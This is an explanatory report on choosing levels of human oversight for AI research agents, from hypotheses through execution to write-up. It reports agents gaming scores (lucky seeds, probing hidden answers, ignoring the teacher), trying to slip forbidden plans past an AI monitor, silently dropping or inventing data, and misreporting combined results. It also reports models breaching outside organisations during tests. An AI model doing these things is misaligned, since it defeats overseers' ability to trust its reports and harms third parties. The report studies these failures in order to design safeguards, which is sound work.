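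Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing research. They measured how similar the proposals were to papers researchers published between January and August 2026, relative to how similar those papers were to each other. The proposals reached about 26% of this human baseline for the literature they cited, but only 18% for their ideas. The models often found the problems researchers were working on but rarely the specific approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

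Similarity to human papers is a questionable measure of a proposal's quality, because an agent might spot an opportunity that everyone else has missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a blind expert review, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. But these reviewers, too, judged the proposals before anyone had carried them out. Some of the models were also small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger agents might do better.

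An agent with poor judgment can still find a good idea if it can try enough of them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three language models each generated and carried out 50 ideas. Many ran successfully, and the best beat the original baseline. When experiments cost a few dollars each, running them may be a better way to rank hypotheses than asking for opinions.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

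Biologists can't try every idea this way, so ranking matters more to them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's system ranks hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal and may add constraints or ideas. AI agents then generate hypotheses, criticize them and revise them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in simulated debates, and each gets an Elo rating, as chess players do.

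In the standard Elo system, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. But winning here means only that an AI judge prefers the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings rose as the system used more computing time, and they caution that the ratings have no independent ground truth behind them.

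In a search for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, oncologists picked five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates. Three inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. The team then asked the system for drugs with no earlier evidence against this disease. Experts picked three, and one worked.

Four successes out of eight is encouraging, although many drugs that work on cells fail in patients. The experts picked from the top of the list, so the tests can't show how much of the success came from the ranking and how much from the experts' choices. Testing a few randomly chosen candidates from lower down would help show whether the ranking added anything.

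On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system worked at level 3, because it narrowed the options and the oncologists made the final choice of which drugs to test. But they would never have seen a useful drug that the system ranked 31st.

### Agents that choose their own hypotheses

The strongest case for a higher level comes from two Anthropic projects with "automated alignment researchers", agents that look for ways to make AI models behave as people intend.

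In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April 2026 project described at the start, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a strong one. They closed 97% of the performance gap, against 23% for two people who had tuned four existing methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set the problem, decided how answers would be scored, and gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents chose their own hypotheses and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of many attempts than of the quality of any one idea.

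The vague directions helped a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a result of almost three times the human baseline for these agents, well short of 97%. Giving the agents a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked much worse than vague directions. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents wasted computing time on them.

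The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked.
- Agents repeated their training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

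Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the test environment. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries.

The honest methods carried over unevenly. The best one closed 94% of the gap on math and 47% on code, while the second-best closed 75% on math but made code results worse. Another of the agents' methods had closed 78% of the gap in the original setting, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, it gained half a point, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

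In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, privacy violations and the habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs. People again chose the problems and the score. They picked three to five public tests for each problem and calculated, for each test,

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

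The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which penalizes neglecting any one test. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable. Within these rules, the agents chose how to train the model and on what data.

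According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The agents' methods carried over better than those from April. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

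Another experiment in the same project is more useful for choosing a level of automation. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, so having a human choose the initial idea made no noticeable difference.

An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a test, and eight involved an attempt to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one category). The team reported none of these methods. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

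### The level for hypotheses

These two projects support a high level of automation when a hypothesis takes few resources to test and people have already chosen a good score. The agents tried far more ideas than people could have, and human guidance about which specific idea to start from didn't help. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) adds that even a modest ability to predict which of two ideas will work better would help in deciding what to run first.

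The case for a lower level is that many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare problems may have no test, which leaves agents with nothing to optimize.

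Agents may also explore too narrowly. In the August project, 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs used the same basic technique. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), which covers 219,655 AI-generated ideas, raises the same concern. A person who adds an unusual direction may therefore contribute more than one who picks a favorite from the agent's list.

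The table gives the highest levels that this evidence seems to support. The levels are inferences, because none of these studies directly compared approval, veto and full delegation.

| Decision | Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and the score | 4: the agent may recommend, but a person chooses | None, because an agent can game a score it didn't choose and would have even more freedom with its own |
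| Generating hypotheses | 7: the agent generates them and reports them all | People supply varied starting directions and can add their own hypotheses |
| Ranking them before any test | 4: the agent recommends an order | The researcher can see the whole list |
| Committing to a cheap trial | 7: the agent runs it and reports | A person has approved the score, and the laboratory has set a spending limit and kept some test data hidden |
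| Committing to an expensive or irreversible trial | 4: the agent recommends and a person chooses | The researcher sees the results of any cheap trials first |

This suggests changing the earlier profile for the running example, in which the researcher picks eight of the 40 hypotheses before any run. The agent could first run a short trial of all 40 for $800, at $20 each. The researcher would then choose using those results as well as the agent's arguments. One run is noisy, so a poor first result should move a hypothesis down the list rather than remove it. The researcher would also have to approve the scoring code before the trials, because a single mistake in it could distort all 40 results.

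### Choices that settle what a result can mean

After choosing a hypothesis, somebody has to decide what would count as evidence for it. The most important choices are the baseline, the metric, the sample size and the stopping rule.

The baseline is what the researcher compares the result with. Suppose the original model agrees with 40% of false claims, a model retrained on examples of admitting error agrees with 30%, and a copy trained on 2,000 ordinary examples agrees with 31%. The examples of admitting error then explain only one of the ten percentage points in the drop, because training on ordinary examples lowers agreement by nine.

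The metric determines what counts as success. For example, a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score on a test made entirely of false claims. Including true claims would expose this, and using several tests also helps. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for only one, the improvement did not generalize.

A sample that is too small can hide a real effect. For two models that answer separate sets of claims, the number of claims each needs is roughly

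n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% takes about 350 claims per model, while a drop from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470.

The conclusions an experiment supports also depend on what counts as one observation. In the follow-up by Si and colleagues, human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures when the analysis treated all 181 reviews as separate observations, but none of the differences was significant when it used one average score for each of the 43 ideas. Similarly, 1,000 answers from one retrained model show how that model behaves, but the laboratory would have to train several copies to find out whether the training would work again.

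The stopping rule determines when to stop collecting data. If the training has no effect, a single test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the agent tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Keeping the best of several repeats causes a similar problem. One of the agents that resubmitted unchanged methods described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above its true average.

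### Approving a plan before the first run

A researcher can check these four choices with little effort by approving a written plan before any run. Reading a two-page plan might take one hour, while checking the settings of all 300 runs might take 30, and correcting the plan takes only a few edits. A program can then compare each run with the plan, so the researcher's decision still applies while they are asleep.

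The August project shows how software can enforce this. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the code matched the paper. The system froze the paper before any results existed, and the evaluator scored only approved code. Any edit to the code needed new approval. The monitors gave these approvals, and people had fixed the evaluation beforehand. A laboratory could use the same mechanism but have a researcher approve the baseline, metric, sample size and stopping rule.

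A plan also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the answer. Si and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before their follow-up, so readers can check which results they set out to look for. They reported that they couldn't confirm one hypothesis, that the human and AI ideas would get different scores after people carried them out, but they did find the significant difference in how far the scores fell.

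Plan approval works only if the person examines the design. In the same follow-up, reviewers of the written proposals rarely discussed experimental details and almost entirely overlooked problems such as missing baselines, which reviewers noticed once the projects were finished. A person asked to approve a persuasive plan might not catch many more of these problems.

One remedy is for the agent to state in advance what it would conclude from several hypothetical results. For example, the researcher could ask what it would conclude if the retrained model answered every false claim with "you may have a point". If the agent would conclude that the training worked, the researcher has found the scoring error before the laboratory spends anything on the experiment.

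Researchers also have to change their plans as they work. In the follow-up, they made about three changes to each idea, often to the datasets, models or metrics. They had to record every change, and Si and colleagues checked that no change altered the central method. A research agent could follow a similar rule and get new approval for any change to the four main choices. If it proposes a change after seeing the results, it should label the new analysis as exploratory and repeat the test on fresh data.

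But too much detail in a plan can do harm. Wen and colleagues found in early trials that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. The workflow led them to run full experiments before checking whether an idea's basic assumption was true, while agents without one ran quick tests first. A plan should therefore specify the comparison that will support the final claim and let the agent decide how to explore.

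### The level for designs

The case for more automation is that agents can already design useful experiments, and people would struggle to review them all. Monitors dealt with 1,601 methods in the August project. Human reviewers also miss design flaws, so requiring their approval for every small experiment would add delay and might not add much protection.

The case for less automation is that some agents tried to exploit the central test in both Anthropic projects, even though people had designed it. Eight of the flagged methods in August involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that had to approve the plan. If an agent also chose the baseline and the metric, it could get an impressive result without breaking any rule, possibly by accident.

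The evidence supports level 7 for exploratory experiments if the agent stays within a budget and can't change the scoring code. For an experiment that will support a claim in the report, the agent can draft and recommend a plan (level 4), but it should start only after the researcher approves the four main choices (level 5). This is also an inference, since no study here measured how many design flaws researchers catch when reviewing plans for approval.

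In the running example, most of the 300 experiments could be exploratory. To test the main claim, the agent could train three copies of the model on examples of admitting error and three on ordinary examples, then evaluate all six on claims it had not used before. These six runs would cost $120. The researcher could spend an hour on the plan for these runs and check all six sets of settings in 36 minutes, which leaves more than eight of the 10 hours for the other decisions.

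## Levels for running experiments, analysing results and writing up

After the researcher approves a plan, the agent runs the experiments, works out what the results show and writes the report. Mistakes get harder to correct at each stage. The laboratory can repeat a bad run for $20, but people may never notice a wrong conclusion drawn from good runs, and a misleading report can hide mistakes made at every earlier stage. The evidence supports a high level of automation for running experiments on a computer, and lower levels for deciding what the results mean and what to report.

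### Experiments that stay inside the computer

Execution is easiest to automate heavily when it consists of bounded computation, meaning programs run on copies of the data, within fixed limits on time and money, and without access to anything outside. The computing system can log each run, anyone can repeat it with the same settings, and stopping it does no damage. The laboratory also knows the most it can lose, which is $6,000 and 48 hours in the running example.

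The AI Scientist, which takes a project from idea to paper, relies on limits of this kind, so nobody has to watch for a run that never ends. When it starts from a code template written by people, each experiment stops after two hours at most, and the system gets up to four attempts to repair code that crashes. When it writes all the code itself, the limit is one hour, according to Clune and his colleagues.

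These limits cap the loss from a failed run, but the agent may still not notice the failure. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five machine-learning papers from 2025 into tasks for agents. It removed each paper's own method but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods that the agents had to beat. An agent built on GPT-5, with 12 hours and $10 per run, succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful run, it also beat the paper's own method.

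Weak ideas were only part of the problem. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told agents the core idea of the missing method, the agents still didn't beat the older methods. Giving the best runs another 12 hours and $10 didn't help either. The table lists the types of failure the researchers found, and its last column lists possible remedies, which the study did not test.

| Failure type | What the agents did | What might limit the harm |
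|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in weak hypotheses | Committed to a method without basic checks, such as reproducing an older result | Requiring the older result before any new run |
| Short-sighted tuning | Kept adjusting settings when the results called for a larger change | A limit on the number of runs per method |
| Non-comparable experiments | Changed several things at once, or changed how they measured success | Locked scoring code and a record of each change |
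| Impatience | Kept patching the first method that ran | Separate agents that start from different methods |
| Poor use of time and money | Started expensive runs before checking the code, or left no time for scoring | A short trial run and a reserved budget |
| Collapse of parallel experiments | Lost track of what they had tried and what had failed | A list of runs kept by the computing system |
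| Limited context | Lost important information as the record of the work grew | A short plan that the software shows the agent at every step |

One agent checked a log file at least six times in the eight hours after its training run stopped. It noticed the file's timestamp hadn't changed, but assumed the computer was slow to write the file. Another agent tried to remove duplicate programs and issued a command to shut down every Python program on the machine, including itself.

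Approval beforehand would probably not have prevented either failure, because both began after the work had started. Software safeguards could have helped more. A program that stops any run whose log hasn't changed for 30 minutes would have cut the eight lost hours to half an hour, and letting the agent see only its own programs would have kept it from shutting down anyone else's.

More recent agents handle the engineering much better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The agents fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer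 writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

OpenAI's experience is a reason not to leave agents alone for long. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). An intervention might mean granting a simple permission or making a correction that saved the task, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, and it excludes unsuccessful tasks. A laboratory that lets its agent work overnight should still expect some of the work to stall or go wrong.

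This lapse wastes a night of computing when the agent is only running bounded computation, but it can be much more serious when the agent spends from a shared budget, uses outside systems or operates machines.

### Money, outside systems and physical experiments

A spending limit controls the laboratory's costs, but it can't ensure that the agent saves enough for the experiments that matter. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it tested its best method at a larger scale. The two Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unused, even though neither of their papers met its own standard for success.

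In the running example, the laboratory could set aside the $120 for the six runs that test the main claim. Even if the agent then wasted the rest of the budget on exploration, there would still be enough money for the main test.

Outside systems are harder to protect because the laboratory may not be able to undo what the agent does there. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models released software that ran on 15 systems. Stopping the model could prevent further actions but couldn't reverse the breaches or guarantee that nobody had copied the software.

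If a test environment isn't properly sealed, harm can continue after the laboratory stops the agent, even if the log and stop button are the same as in a sealed one. The laboratory should choose the level according to what it can undo, and check that the environment is sealed before the agent starts. An agent's skill is no reason to lower its limit on harmless runs, nor does it make an action outside the environment reversible.

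This problem can arise on a small scale even in ordinary research. One of the Opus agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project's code repository. A laboratory can cancel a token within minutes, but it can't undo anything someone has already done with it.

Experiments on people also have effects outside the computer. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes agents that conducted three studies of human cognition. People launched and monitored the experiments, while the agents analysed the data and drafted the papers on their own. This division is sensible because an agent can repeat an analysis but can't undo a participant's bad experience.

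At A-Lab, the self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix and heat powders, an instrument measures the product, and software identifies the crystalline compounds in it. Lawrence Berkeley is one of three US federal laboratories where researchers have developed fully automated materials laboratories, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

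Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny raised doubts about whether A-Lab's software had correctly identified the dozens of inorganic compounds the lab made. Even if the robots followed every recipe exactly, the laboratory could have counted the wrong material as a success. If the software also uses a misidentified compound to choose the next recipe, one mistake can misdirect several experiments. A laboratory can limit the damage by keeping the samples and raw measurements so that someone can check the identifications.

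Some physical mistakes cannot be repaired in this way. Li and colleagues place agents that learn from physical experiments at a separate level of their autonomy scale, above agents that work only with computation. They point out that an error in text can lead to a faulty physical experiment. If an agent writes grams instead of milligrams, the result in a simulation is a wrong number, but in a laboratory it could be the use of 1,000 times too much of a reactive chemical.

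A separate safety device could block that instruction. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) explain in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that a language model may be only one component of an automated laboratory, alongside planning programs, robot controllers, sensors and safety interlocks. An interlock blocks an action under unsafe conditions, for example by keeping a furnace off while its door is open. The laboratory can give the agent more freedom if the interlocks work independently and the agent can't change them.

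### The level for execution

High automation lets the laboratory run far more experiments, and having a person approve each one would usually add delay without catching the faults that appear later. The argument for keeping a person involved is that agents misread failed runs and some actions can't be repeated or reversed. The levels below are meant to address both arguments, but they are inferences because none of these studies compared levels directly.

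| Action | Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Running approved code in a sealed environment | 8: the agent reports only if asked | The computing system keeps the log, enforces the limits and stops stalled runs |
| Repairing code and repeating a crashed run | 7: the agent acts and reports | The agent can't change the scoring code |
| Spending more than the limit | 5: a person approves | The laboratory has reserved money for the main test |
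| Changing anything on an outside system | 5: a person approves | The request says what the laboratory could undo |
| A physical experiment with approved materials and settings | 7: the agent acts and reports | Independent interlocks work, and the laboratory keeps samples and raw measurements |
| A physical experiment with new materials or settings | 5: a person approves | Somebody qualified has checked the hazards |

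The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. The levels for physical experiments depend more on how serious a mistake would be than on any measured error rate, and a laboratory that handles dangerous materials might reasonably set them lower.

### Computing a statistic and deciding what it shows

Analysis includes calculating numbers and deciding what they mean, and an agent can be good at one but poor at the other. In the earlier scoring example, the share of "you're right" answers to 1,000 false claims fell from 40% to 15%. An agent can calculate the margin of error on this drop, about four percentage points, and anyone with the saved answers can check it.

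Testing the model on 10,000 more claims would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't settle whether "you may have a point" also counts as agreement. The added precision might even make the result more convincing when it measures the wrong thing.

The two unpublished papers are a good test of this part of analysis. The researchers who wrote them had worked on the same questions for months, and they graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

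The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when a model's input data no longer matches the data it was built for. The agent tried six ways of using signals inside the model, mostly on data it had artificially altered. None worked well, and the agent concluded that the model had no useful internal signals. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts can't rule out every other signal. He also thought the paper added little to earlier research.

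The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, an author of the original study, found the experiments hard to understand and thought the agent had made some choices after seeing the results. The traits it studied looked hand-picked, it didn't justify its small training set, and one of its measures may have been circular. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

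The agents' main problem was not arithmetic or dishonesty. They supplied code to reproduce their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped their more attractive early claims when the evidence contradicted them. One agent found a statistical error behind a result that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding.

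Criticism from a separate AI reviewer didn't fix the papers either. The agents could ask it to read their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have improved the experiments. The agent studying changed data had rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had about 110 hours left.

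Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused them. Newer models could still do better.

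### Choosing which results count

An agent can also calculate every result correctly and then choose among them badly. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested this by giving two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, five candidate results each to choose from. A sound choice would depend on the training and validation scores, which are meant for developing a method, and ignore the test scores.

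Luo and colleagues then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the others. Agent Laboratory's chance of choosing the best candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist chose the worst candidate nearly half the time. Both systems gave the test scores to the language model that chose the winner, so a high test score could help a poor candidate win.

When a system picks the highest test score, it credits the method with some performance that is due to luck, as it does when it keeps the best of several repeats. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to withhold the test scores until the agent has made its choice.

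Combining results can mislead too. In one ResearchGym task, an agent had to match images to text and text to images. One setup scored 79.0% in the first direction and 0.1% in the second, while another scored 0.1% in the first and 79.26% in the second. Both high scores came from real runs, but the agent reported them as if one method had achieved both.

These findings support automating the calculations and keeping a person in charge of the conclusions. Human researchers also choose convenient results and overstate what they show, while an agent can at least apply the same calculation to every run. An AI reviewer can point out weaknesses that a tired researcher would miss, but the agents that received such criticism didn't use it well, so the laboratory can't yet rely on it to correct a bad conclusion.

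The evidence seems to support level 7 for calculating statistics, checking them and listing possible explanations. It supports level 4 for the verdict on a hypothesis, where the agent recommends and the researcher decides. The agent should still need approval to exclude a run (level 5). These levels are again inferences, since none of the studies tested whether a researcher would have made a better final decision.

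### The AI Scientist from first version to *Nature*

The AI Scientist has a longer public record than most systems that write papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced it as a fully automated pipeline that produced papers for about $15 each and reviewed them. People supplied the code templates it started from, which limited what it could study.

A second version, published in 2025, can write its own starting code. It explores many variations of an experiment as a branching tree, and a language model chooses which branches to continue. The latest account, published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions. The table shows what the system does and what people choose.

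| Part of the work | What the system does | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposes hypotheses and discards those too close to published work | The research area |
| Experiments | Writes, runs and repairs code | The time limits, some suggested datasets and, in the older version, a code template |
| Analysis | Takes notes, makes plots and picks the most promising branch | The instructions for judging branches |
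| Paper | Writes each section and searches for citations in up to 20 rounds | The format |
| Review | Combines five automated reviews into a decision to accept or reject | The review guidelines |
| Submission | No part | Which papers to submit, and where |

Published scales place this system at different levels, partly because they weight the choices in the last column differently. Its best-known result depended on those choices. The team gave the system the theme of a workshop on negative results in deep learning, selected its most promising outputs at every stage, and submitted three papers. They looked for a suitable topic, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. They didn't edit the papers.

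The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of them AI-generated. Reviewers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored too low to be accepted. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring one, but the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three.

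Sakana AI, the company behind the system, calls this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer review. The article in *Nature* is more cautious. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at most one got in would be about one in five. So the result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it does so.

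The team also built an automated reviewer to measure whether the system's papers were improving. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy was 66%, matching that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer also accepts and the share of papers rejected by the conference that it also rejects.

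The automated reviewer and the human reviewers have the same balanced accuracy but make different mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in the earlier experiment accepted only 17%. Human reviewers, however, rejected far more of the good papers. A laboratory that wants to stop weak reports would do better with the stricter human reviewers. It should also be careful with the claim that newer models write better papers, because it relies on the automated reviewer's judgment.

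Clune and his colleagues list the system's common faults, including underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the main idea, and invented or inaccurate citations. A reader can check a citation by looking it up, but wrong code is harder to notice because the paper may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does.

### The report as a window on the project

Most people learn what happened in the earlier stages of a project from its report. Someone who reads only the report sees the hypotheses, design, runs and analysis as the agent chose to present them. If the agent leaves out a failed comparison, the researcher can't question it, even though they have the authority to. Automating the write-up therefore reduces the laboratory's control over stages it never meant to hand over.

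Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested often used only part of the data they were given, or made up new data, without mentioning it in the paper. Undark reports that The AI Scientist sometimes claimed an accuracy of 95% or 100% on a task where the researchers had deliberately mislabelled some of the data. With 20% of the test labels wrong, a perfect method should score only about 80%. The researchers found no clear sign that the systems had looked at the test answers. In several cases, the high scores came from testing on smaller or invented datasets.

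They then built an AI auditor to measure how well a reader can detect flaws from the paper alone, and tested it on equal numbers of flawed and sound projects. It classified 53.7% of them correctly when given only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

The difference is clearer on the measure of control introduced earlier (the share of faulty work rejected minus the share of sound work rejected). In a balanced set, this equals twice the percentage accuracy minus 100. The auditor therefore scored about 7 points with the paper alone, which means it could barely tell good projects from bad ones, and 63 points with the full records.

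A human expert might notice more than this auditor did. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws and gave the auditor rules for finding those types, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. But no expert could detect a discarded dataset if the paper never mentions it and the results look plausible.

An honest report can also be hard to understand. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't conceal their experiments, but Africa complained that one paper's dense, heavily hedged prose often obscured what the agent had done and found. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Including every caveat and detail doesn't necessarily help a reader find the one choice that matters.

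### Who vouches for the report

A person who signs a paper normally vouches for its claims, and should be able to answer questions about them and correct them if they are wrong. An agent can write an answer or a correction, but it has no career or reputation to lose if a claim is false, and the laboratory may have replaced it by the time somebody asks. A person therefore has to take responsibility for what the agent writes.

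That responsibility is meaningless if the person can't check the claims. Suppose the 12-page report in the running example makes 25 factual claims, and tracing each one to its runs takes six minutes. Checking them all would take two and a half of the researcher's 10 hours. The researcher would also need the complete list of runs, because tracing the report's claims can't show whether it leaves out an important result.

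The papers generated by The AI Scientist were withdrawn to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating such work. Luo and colleagues suggest, as one such standard, that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for AI-generated research. An AI auditor could search them first, so nobody would have to read them all.

### The level for the write-up

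There is a good case for automating most of the writing. A draft is easy to change and harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory, and researchers could use the time saved to check the results. People also leave out inconvenient findings, so writing the report by hand does not guarantee a complete account. An agent could improve on the usual paper by linking every number to the run that produced it.

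Caution is warranted because the researcher would judge the agent's work mainly by the agent's own description of it. Better writing could make this worse if it made the researcher less likely to suspect omissions. The harm would also extend beyond the laboratory once others relied on the report.

The evidence supports level 7 for drafting the text, making the figures and linking numbers to runs, provided that the computing system keeps the records and the agent can't edit them. Choosing what to report and how strongly to state it should stay at level 4, and releasing the report at level 5. This is inferred from what reports leave out, since these studies didn't compare reports written at different levels. The researcher should look through the list of runs before opening the draft, so that the agent's account isn't their first view of the project.

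## Whether stages can be set at separate levels

An automation profile gives each stage its own level. A laboratory could let its agent test hypotheses freely and still require approval for the final report. But that approval is worth little if the person giving it can't judge the work, and decisions at earlier stages can leave them unable to do so. A laboratory therefore can't sensibly choose the level for one stage without considering the others.

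### Forty hypotheses and one positive result

Suppose the agent in the running example tests all 40 of its hypotheses, and none of them is true. At the usual 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of looking positive anyway. The expected number of false positives is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the chance of at least one, if the tests are independent, is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87.

So a project with no true hypotheses has an 87% chance of producing at least one result that looks like a finding. If the tests share data, such as the answers of one baseline model, that chance would usually be lower, but the expected number of such results would still be two.

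Now suppose the researcher's only decision is whether to approve the report, which presents one positive result with a p-value of 0.01. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in only 1% of tests. The researcher repeats the calculation and compares the settings with the plan, and both are correct. The result is fairly good evidence if the agent ran one test, but if it ran 40, there was a 33% chance of at least one p-value that low even if none of the hypotheses were true. The researcher can't tell how many tests the agent ran unless the report includes the number.

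Once the researcher knows the number of tests, they can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by that number, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but it makes real effects harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold has only about a one in three chance at the stricter one.

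It is often better to test the winning hypothesis once more on fresh data. A false finding has a 5% chance of passing the second test, so the chance that the project ends with a false positive falls from 87% to about 4% (0.87 × 0.05). This works even if the researcher doesn't know how many hypotheses the agent tried, provided the agent gets only one attempt at the second test.

The attempts are easy to undercount. If the agent tried three scoring rules on each of 40 hypotheses, it had up to 120 chances to find something, but a report could truthfully mention only the 40 hypotheses. The count should come from the computing system's log. Ding and colleagues give several reasons a finished manuscript may not be a discovery, including that its result was picked afterwards from many attempts. They also recorded whether developers disclosed how they selected results, but their two coders agreed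 on this less often than on which materials the developers had released.

The quality of the hypotheses also affects how much the researcher can trust a positive result. In the next table, each test is assumed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true hypothesis.

| True hypotheses among the 40 | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
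| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.95 | 71% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.0 | 6% |

The analysis is equally good in every row and could be automated to the same level. But a researcher who accepts every positive result would be wrong 6% of the time in the last row and 71% in the second. A laboratory that lets its agent test more speculative hypotheses should therefore demand stronger evidence at the analysis stage.

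### What a shortlist hides

A shortlist limits the researcher in a similar way. Suppose one of the 40 hypotheses is much better than the rest, and the agent shows the researcher eight. The chance that the researcher picks the best one is

P(it is on the list) × P(the researcher recognizes it there).

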